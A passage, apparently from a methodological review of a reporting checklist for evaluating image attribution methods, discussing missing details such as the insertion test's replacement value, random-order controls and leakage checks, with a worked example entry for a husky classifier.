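| The test's replacement value | Not separately |
| Original classifier or verification model | No, R9 accepts a test with either |
| Removal order and random control | Not explicitly |
| Checks for mask leakage and value leakage | No |

One of the checklist's own examples shows why the missing items matter. It describes Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 with a blurred image as the reference, and reports an area of 0.74 under the insertion curve, but omits which replacement the insertion test used. The meaning of 0.74 depends on that choice, because if the test also started from the blurred image, the shared reference gave the attribution an advantage it would not have had with a black or grey start. The example also gives no result for random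 order, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

Sarpong and Commey acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that both insertion and deletion depend on the replacement, so a careful author might mention the replacement under R10, the item on known weaknesses. They also recommend the Quantus library to compute the scores, but naming the library is not enough because its default noise for interpolation is a tenth of the amount that Rong and colleagues used.

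For the husky classifier, a more complete entry under R9 could read: "We tested the original classifier with its weights unchanged. We removed 20% of patches in both orders, using shifted attribution maps as the control. After we removed the top-ranked patches, accuracy was 58% using the mean colour (control 80%) and 69% using interpolation (control 85%). Black fill failed the control, and diffusion inpainting restored the snow." The entry should also give the patch size, the noise added during interpolation, and the variation between repeated runs.
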